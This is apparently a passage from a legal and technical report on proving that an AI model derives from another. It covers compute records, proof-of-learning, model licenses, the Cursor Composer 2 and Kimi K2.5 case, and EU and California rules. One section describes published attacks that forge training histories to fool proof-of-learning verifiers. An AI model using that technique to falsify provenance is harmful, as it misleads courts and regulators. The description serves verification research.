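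Computing bills help show whether a defendant trained its model from scratch, because doing so costs far more than fine-tuning. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. For a model with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens, that is 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or 8.4 × 10²² operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 58,000 hours. Fine-tuning the same model on 20 billion tokens would take about 580 hours. If the defendant paid for only 1,000 hours on such a chip, its claim to have trained this model from scratch would be hard to believe.

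A computing bill large enough to cover training doesn't prove that the company trained the disputed model itself, since it could have spent the money on a failed model and then copied a better one. The dates, names of the computing jobs and sizes of the saved files also have to fit the disputed model. Records held by a cloud provider are more persuasive than the defendant's own because the defendant can't easily rewrite them.

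Companies that buy models from vendors are in a weaker position. Yiruike blamed an outside developer but couldn't produce that developer's records. A buyer can avoid this problem by requiring the vendor to keep the checkpoints and logs and hand them over in a dispute.

### Proof of learning and its weaknesses

A dishonest defendant might invent a training history for a copied model. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a way to check such histories in *Proof-of-Learning* in 2021. It works as follows:

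- During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the settings and a record of which data it used between them.
- A verifier checks that the first set of weights looks like a random draw from the distribution the developer claims to have used. If training began from an existing model, the developer must supply a history for that model too.
- The verifier picks some of the intervals, usually those in which the weights changed most.
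- It repeats the training for each of these intervals and checks that the result is close to the next saved checkpoint.

Repeating 1% of the training costs roughly 1% as much as the original run, which is affordable for a small model but could be expensive for a leading one. Because chips differ in how they round numbers, the verifier has to tolerate small differences in the results. The developer also has to save the optimizer's state, the running averages that training software uses to decide how much to change each weight. These can take up more space than the weights.

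Forgers can exploit the tolerance. Suppose a copied model's weights are a distance of 100 from a set of random weights, and the verifier accepts any difference below 1. The forger draws a straight line between the two sets of weights and saves 200 points along it as "checkpoints", each 0.5 from the next. The forger then claims to have used a tiny learning rate. When the verifier repeats the training between two checkpoints, the weights barely move, so they end up about 0.5 from the next checkpoint and the forgery passes.

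This is a simplified version of an attack in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), by a group that included several of the method's inventors. The verifier checks the largest changes first, so another of their attacks adds a few large, genuine training steps as decoys. They concluded that nobody could design a provably secure version without a better understanding of how training works. A 2022 paper, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, had already shown that a forger could slightly alter training data so that each step appeared to lead toward the copied weights, with less computation than honest training.

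Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud suggested further checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). One relies on a model's tendency to be unusually good at predicting text it has just seen. A genuine checkpoint should therefore predict the data from the interval before it especially well, while a point on a forger's straight line probably won't. They also suggested fixing the random seed and committing to the training data in advance, which leaves a forger less freedom to choose a convenient history. These checks catch the known attacks the paper considers, but a new attack might evade them.

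A civil court doesn't need a training history that is impossible to forge, because it can compare the checkpoints with cloud bills, engineers' messages and sworn testimony, and a forger would have to make all of them agree. A developer can make forgery harder by depositing a dated hash of each checkpoint during training. If the defendant deposited the earliest hashes before the accuser finished its model, the defendant couldn't have built those checkpoints from the accuser's finished weights.

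## From proof of derivation to breach of a license or coverage by a regulation

Suppose a weight comparison shows that a company built its product on Llama 4, and the company admits it. Whether it broke Meta's terms may depend on where it is based. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, companies based in the EU have no right to build on Llama's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A company based elsewhere can build on the same model and sell the result in Europe. The two companies could have identical weights, so a fingerprint couldn't show which one was in breach.

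### What counts as a derivative

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) places duties on anyone who distributes or offers Llama, "any derivative works thereof", or a product or AI model that contains them. They must supply a copy of the license and prominently display "Built with Llama". The license doesn't define "derivative works". In US copyright law, the phrase means a work based on an earlier one, such as a translation or the film version of a novel. A fine-tuned or merged Llama model fits that description fairly well.

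The Llama 3 license covered products that "use" the model, and Meta changed the word to "contain" in version 3.1 (Mitchell, 2024, *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*). A defendant whose training changed every weight might argue that its model no longer "contains" anything of Meta's. A similarity score can show how close the weights remain, but a judge has to decide what "contain" means.

A model trained on Llama's outputs may include nothing from Llama itself, so Meta doesn't require its developer to display "Built with Llama". But if the developer distributes the model, the model's name must begin with "Llama". The earlier Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses prohibited developers from using outputs to train other models.

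The definition in Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* is much broader. "Model Derivatives" include modifications of Gemma, works based on it, and any other model created by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or outputs "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". The terms expressly mention distillation and training on synthetic data. So a student model with entirely new weights can be a derivative under these terms, even though a weight comparison would correctly find no match.

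The words "in order to" add a question about purpose. A company that trained a spam filter on Gemma's answers could argue that it wanted to detect spam, not to imitate Gemma. An expert can measure how similarly two models behave, but the developers' plans and messages are better evidence of what they were trying to do.

Google's wording closely follows the CreativeML Open RAIL-M license, which accompanied the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. OpenRAIL licenses let people use and modify a model but prohibit certain harmful uses. The CreativeML license also counts distilled models and models trained on synthetic data as derivatives if their developers meant them to perform like the original. Anyone who passes on a derivative must pass on the use restrictions too.

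Moonshot's license for Kimi K2.5 is a standard MIT software license with one extra paragraph. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), the version for the related model Kimi K2, mentions "derivative works" without defining them and has no rule about training on outputs. It defines the licensed "Software" as software and documentation, without mentioning weights, so a defendant could argue that it doesn't cover them. That argument would not be very convincing, because Moonshot published the license alongside the weights. The newer license in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* removes the doubt by listing weights and parameters, and it expressly allows fine-tuning.

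| License | Fine-tunes and merges | Models trained on outputs | What triggers the main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Probably, as "derivative works" | Separate rule: the name must begin with "Llama" | Distributing the model or offering a product that contains it |
| Gemma before version 4 | Yes | Yes, if the aim is to perform like Gemma | Sharing the model, including as a hosted service |
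| CreativeML Open RAIL-M | Yes | Yes, if the aim is to perform like the original | Sharing the model, including as a hosted service |
| Kimi K2.5 | Probably, as "derivative works" | No rule | Using it in a product above a revenue or user threshold |

None of the four licenses has a special rule for merged models. A developer that merges models with different licenses will generally have to follow the terms of each, and an expert may need to identify every parent model.

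The license terms depend on the model's version as well as its family. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced in April that the model was the first Gemma released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license. That license doesn't prohibit training on outputs, and its notice requirements apply to people who distribute copies, not to those who only run a service. An expert who reports that a model "derives from Gemma" therefore hasn't told the court which terms apply. If the fingerprint can't distinguish one version from the next, the accuser needs download records or the defendant's training files to identify it.

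### Thresholds and required notices

The Llama 4 license requires separate permission from Meta for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The count includes affiliates' users and covers the calendar month before the model's release on April 5, 2025. A company that passed 700 million users a year later wouldn't need this permission, no matter how much of Llama its product contained.

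Some duties also require judgment, such as displaying "Built with Llama" prominently. Meta writes in its FAQ that it wouldn't consider the notice prominent if it appeared only on the last page of a four-page article. A court would interpret the license itself, but a defendant could point to Meta's published examples if Meta later took a stricter view.

Hosted services are another source of dispute. Many companies answer requests without ever giving customers a copy of their model. The Gemma terms treat this as distribution, while the notice requirement in the standard part of the MIT license applies only to copies of the software.

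### Composer 2

Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 on March 19, 2026, without naming the model it was built on. Within hours, a developer known on X as Fynn routed the product's traffic through a program on their own computer and found a model name in a request. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, the name was "accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Anysphere is Cursor's developer, and "k2p5" and "rl" evidently stand for K2.5 and reinforcement learning. Composer 2's tokenizer reportedly matched Kimi's too, but this was weaker evidence.

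The name alone could have been a label left over from an earlier experiment, but nobody needed to run a fingerprint test because Cursor admitted the connection within about a day. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger as saying, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base".

With derivation settled, the question was whether Cursor had followed the license. Under the license's extra paragraph, a company must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" on the user interface of any commercial product that uses the model or a derivative work and has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A user quoted this paragraph in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* and asked why Cursor hadn't complied.

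The newsletter Natural 20 put Cursor's reported revenue at $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, which is more than eight times the threshold. The clause applies to the product the model is used for, which seems to mean the coding tool as a whole, though Cursor could argue that Composer 2 is a separate product with smaller revenue. A court would settle this by examining accounts and interpreting "product", and comparing weights would not help with either.

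The display duty is easier to check. The clause requires the name on the user interface. The launch post didn't name Kimi, but a mention there wouldn't have satisfied the clause. Screenshots of the interface from the days after the launch would show whether the name appeared. VentureBeat wrote that Cursor may not originally have met the requirement.

Even a missing notice wouldn't establish a breach if Cursor had separate permission. Moonshot publicly confirmed a partnership with Cursor through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. The agreements among the three companies may have waived the display duty, replaced the public license or left the duty in place. *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, a blog post by deepakness, reports that earlier posts from Kimi disappeared and that some people speculated that Cursor had paid for a license only after the story spread. The signed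 agreements and their dates would resolve that question.

Moonshot's later Kimi K3 license keeps the K2.5 license's display rule but adds an exemption for companies that use the model through Moonshot's "certified inference partners". It also requires a company to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if it gives others broad access to a language model as a service and, together with its affiliates, earns more than $20 million over any 12 months. A product like Cursor's might not need this agreement, because the rule excludes products that offer the model only within specific features. Moonshot no longer calls the license a modified MIT license, as Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

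### When a modifier becomes a provider in Europe

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is a model that can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Applying the Act therefore requires a way to decide when a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself.

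Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the changes significantly affect the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", according to the passage quoted by PYMNTS. As a practical measure, the Commission assumes a change is significant if it took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

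Sometimes the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took to train and can't estimate it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. The second threshold can be very strict. If a model without systemic risk took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a modifier who didn't know this would reach the threshold at about 3.3 × 10²² operations, 30 times fewer than the 10²⁴ that would apply if they knew.

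The rule applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much computing it uses. The original provider and an outsider could therefore do the same training on the same weights, and only the outsider would become the provider of a new model.

The July 2025 guidelines still seem to be in force. The Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the summary in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the modifier rule, and the European Commission still had the guidelines on its website in late August 2026. The guidelines aren't binding, however. The Commission's *General FAQ* states that each case needs its own assessment and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

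Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. If the base supplied a share *s* of the total, the modification used (1 − *s*)/*s* times as much computing as the original. With *s* at about 0.25, the modification used about three times as much, or about nine times the threshold of one third. A modifier reaches the threshold when the base's share falls to 75%.

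Robinson's figure was a rough public statement, and a regulator would want to know how Cursor calculated it. The annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines gives two methods for estimating compute, one based on the hardware used and the other on the model's architecture. Cursor also describes separate machines that generated the model's attempts at coding tasks during reinforcement learning, and Robinson may or may not have counted their computation. But these details would have to change the ratio by a factor of nine to bring Composer 2 below the threshold.

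Cursor would have a better argument on generality. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, but it allows exceptions for models that lack significant generality. Cursor could argue that Composer 2 is specialized for coding, and the Commission might answer that the model can handle many kinds of written task. Tests of the model's abilities would help decide this more than evidence that it derives from Kimi, since further training can narrow what a model does.

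If Cursor does count as a provider and offers the model in the EU, its duties cover only the modification, so it would have to document its own changes and new training data but not Moonshot's. The consequences could be greater if the total training compute exceeded 10²⁵ operations, because the Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk. For example, if Kimi K2.5 had taken 3 × 10²⁴ operations, Composer 2's total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵.

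A fingerprint doesn't measure any of this. Long training often weakens a match, but the amount of change in the weights also depends on the learning rate and the data, so an expert can't convert a similarity score into a number of operations. Heavy training also makes Cursor more likely to be a provider in its own right under the AI Act, but it doesn't stop Composer 2 from being a derivative work under Moonshot's license.

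Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand the relevant documents directly from providers of general-purpose models. Its powers to enforce these duties began on August 2, 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A fingerprint could still be useful if a company claimed to have trained its model from scratch, because a match would give the Commission a reason to ask about an undisclosed base model.

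### A California law that counts fine-tuning

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier model. Developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million have larger duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

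The California law counts the total computing used for the original training and the modification, while the European guideline uses the ratio of the modification's computing to the original's. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and another 2 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune would exceed California's threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. But the fine-tuning used about 22% as much computing as the original training, so it would fall short of the EU's one-third threshold.

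The wording can be read in two ways when a company fine-tunes somebody else's model. The company could argue that it should count only the computing it used itself, while the state could argue that the original training run counts no matter who paid for it. Evidence of derivation would matter under the state's reading because it would show that there was an earlier run to count. The state would still need to know how much computing that run used.

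### Who agreed to the license

An accuser suing for breach of contract has to show that the defendant agreed to the terms and broke them, and it needs evidence of its losses to recover substantial damages. Under the Llama 4 license, a person accepts by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the model. American courts are often reluctant to bind people who had no reasonable notice of the terms, so a click is better evidence of agreement than use alone. A model's weights can pass through several websites, and a developer who downloaded them from the last one may never have seen the original license.

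The Gemma terms go further and treat the use of any "Model Derivative" as acceptance. A model trained on Gemma's outputs can be a Model Derivative. If a student trained a model on Gemma text found on a public website, the terms would treat the student as having accepted them just by using that model. A court would probably want more evidence of an agreement than that use.

Commercial terms of service raise the same problem. As Tiwari explains, a ban on using outputs to train competing models binds the customer who accepted it, but not necessarily a company that buys the outputs from a data broker. Even strong watermark evidence that a student model was trained on Claude's outputs, for instance, wouldn't show that its developer had agreed to Anthropic's terms. An accuser would need to link the defendant to the accounts that collected the text, or find another claim against someone who knowingly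 bought it.

Licensors can usually enforce open-source licenses through copyright law. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that someone who ignores the conditions of an open-source license can be liable for copyright infringement as well as breach of contract. Copyright helps a licensor against someone who never agreed to the terms, because copying protected software without permission is unlawful even without a contract. Licensors of AI models can rely on this only if copyright protects the weights.

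### Whether copyright protects weights

To prove copyright infringement, a plaintiff has to show that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. Whether model weights can be copyrighted is unsettled in the United States.

The main objection to copyright in model weights is that they may lack a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused copyright for an image because the applicant had named a machine as its only author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Developers choose a model's design and training data, but an automated process calculates the weights. A defendant could also argue that weights are functional, since they determine how a program behaves, and that copyright doesn't protect methods of operation.

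A developer could reply that Thaler had disclaimed any human authorship, whereas many people make creative choices when they select data, write examples and decide how a model should behave. Copyright can protect a collection of facts if somebody selected or arranged them creatively. But these choices affect the model's weights only indirectly. A developer's copyright claim looks stronger for its source code, documentation and original training examples, so an accuser should check whether the defendant copied those as well.

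If weights are protected, the accuser must still show that the suspect model is substantially similar to the protected work. This would be easy for a quantized copy. It would be much harder for a heavily retrained model like Llemma, even though the permutation test easily detects its origin. The test can identify a small inherited pattern with great confidence, but it doesn't measure how much protected material remains.

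### Trade secrets, computer access and unfair competition

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. Public weights can't qualify, but the private weights behind a commercial service probably can. A strong match with private weights would be useful evidence that the defendant used them. The accuser would also have to show how it protected the weights, and that the defendant obtained or used them in a way the law forbids. The law could treat a company that innocently downloaded a leaked model very differently from the employee who leaked it.

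A service's replies are much harder to describe as secret, since any customer can ask for them. Tiwari finds possible support for a trade-secret claim in *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a case about insurance quotes. The defendants had hired a hacker who scraped 43 million quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court reasoned in 2020 that anyone could look up individual quotes, but that using a bot to collect more than anyone could collect by hand might be improper. In 2024, it upheld a finding against the defendants. Someone who distills a model also collects replies on a huge scale, but a paying customer has express permission to send queries, whereas Compulife's website gave no permission for bots.

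The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, has a similar limit because it forbids unauthorized access. Tiwari argues that a customer with a valid, paid account is using the service as designed, even if the customer's purpose breaks its terms. An accuser has a better argument if the defendant used false identities or returned after being blocked. Evidence of either can come from account records but not from a comparison of the models.

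Unfair-competition law varies widely between countries. The Beijing court in the Douyin case protected a developer's investment in its model without needing to find a copyright in the weights. This kind of claim is harder to win under American law. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), a company had copied an old television series whose copyright had expired, edited it and sold it as its own. The Supreme Court held that this wasn't a false statement about the "origin" of the goods under federal trademark law, because the company had produced the tapes it sold. A developer that sells someone else's model under a new name could rely on the same reasoning. State laws may offer other claims, but federal copyright law overrides some that amount to a complaint about copying.

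### The case for and against distillation

In *Stealing the mind of a machine*, Karim (2026) compares distillation to attending a professor's public lectures and making a shorter course from the notes. The student learns from the professor without copying the professor's brain. On this view, distillation imitates behavior, which copyright doesn't protect. If the AI-generated replies have no human author, training on them doesn't infringe copyright either.

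The comparison is less convincing for a commercial service that requires customers to agree not to train competing models. Tiwari agrees that distillation is "not obviously illegal" but considers that a gap in the law, because a competitor can take much of a model's value without breaking into anything. Tiwari proposes a federal law against systematic, large-scale extraction designed to replicate a competitor's model, with room for research, benchmarking and making products work together. The volume, pattern and purpose of the queries would distinguish such extraction from ordinary use.

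Opponents of such a law can point out that the leading developers trained their own models on other people's writing. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies wasn't. A company that defends its own training as fair use may find it awkward to object when others learn from its model. However, people who open an account with an AI company may promise not to learn from its model, which book buyers don't usually do.

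Even that promise may not always be enforceable. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social media company X against Bright Data, which had collected public posts. The judge thought X was trying to use its terms to create a private version of copyright over material it didn't own. An accused distiller could make the same argument about machine-written replies. The AI company could answer that it generates the replies itself, at considerable cost, for customers who have agreed to specific terms.

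Two bills in Congress target distillation by foreign companies, so neither would cover an American company that distilled another company's model. H.R. 8283 was introduced in April 2026 and the Senate's BLADE Act in August. Neither had left committee when Tiwari wrote, although the House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted to send H.R. 8283 forward. In September, three US security agencies called industrial-scale distillation by six Chinese companies a national security threat.

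For now, an accuser's best claim will often be breach of contract against the customer who collected the model's outputs. A permissive license can leave the accuser with no claim. Developers can train on Llama 4's outputs if they name the resulting model as its license requires, and Moonshot's licenses don't prohibit training on Kimi's outputs.

### What a test can contribute to each element

The table separates what an expert can test from what the accuser or regulator must prove in other ways. The rows come from different licenses and legal claims, so no case would need all of them.

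| Legal element | What a test can contribute | Other proof needed |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant's model includes the accuser's weights | Strong evidence from a weight comparison with a measured error rate | Proof that the tested file is the model the defendant used or sold |
| A particular version of the source model, with its own license | Closer matches with some versions than with others | Download records, release dates and early checkpoints |
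| Training on the source model's outputs | Evidence from a text watermark, or weaker evidence from similar replies | Account logs and the defendant's training data |
| An aim to make the new model perform like the original | A measure of how similarly the two models behave | Training plans, instructions to staff and internal messages |
| The defendant's agreement to the terms | None | Account records, signed contracts or proof of notice |
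| A revenue or user threshold | None | Accounts and user numbers for the right product and period |
| A missing notice or license copy | None | Screenshots and copies of what the defendant distributed |
| No separate permission | None | Agreements with the developer and any hosting company, with their dates |
| More than a third of the original training compute (EU) | Identification of the original model | Computing records for both the original and the modification |
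| More than 10²⁶ operations in total (California) | Evidence of an earlier training run that may count | Computing records and a ruling on whose computing counts |
| Copying of material protected by copyright | A measure of how much of the original weights remains | Human authorship, ownership and substantial similarity |
| Misappropriation of a trade secret | Evidence that the defendant used private weights | Secrecy measures and proof of how the defendant obtained or used the weights |
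| Unfair competition | Evidence that the defendant used the accuser's work | The conduct and harm that the particular law requires |
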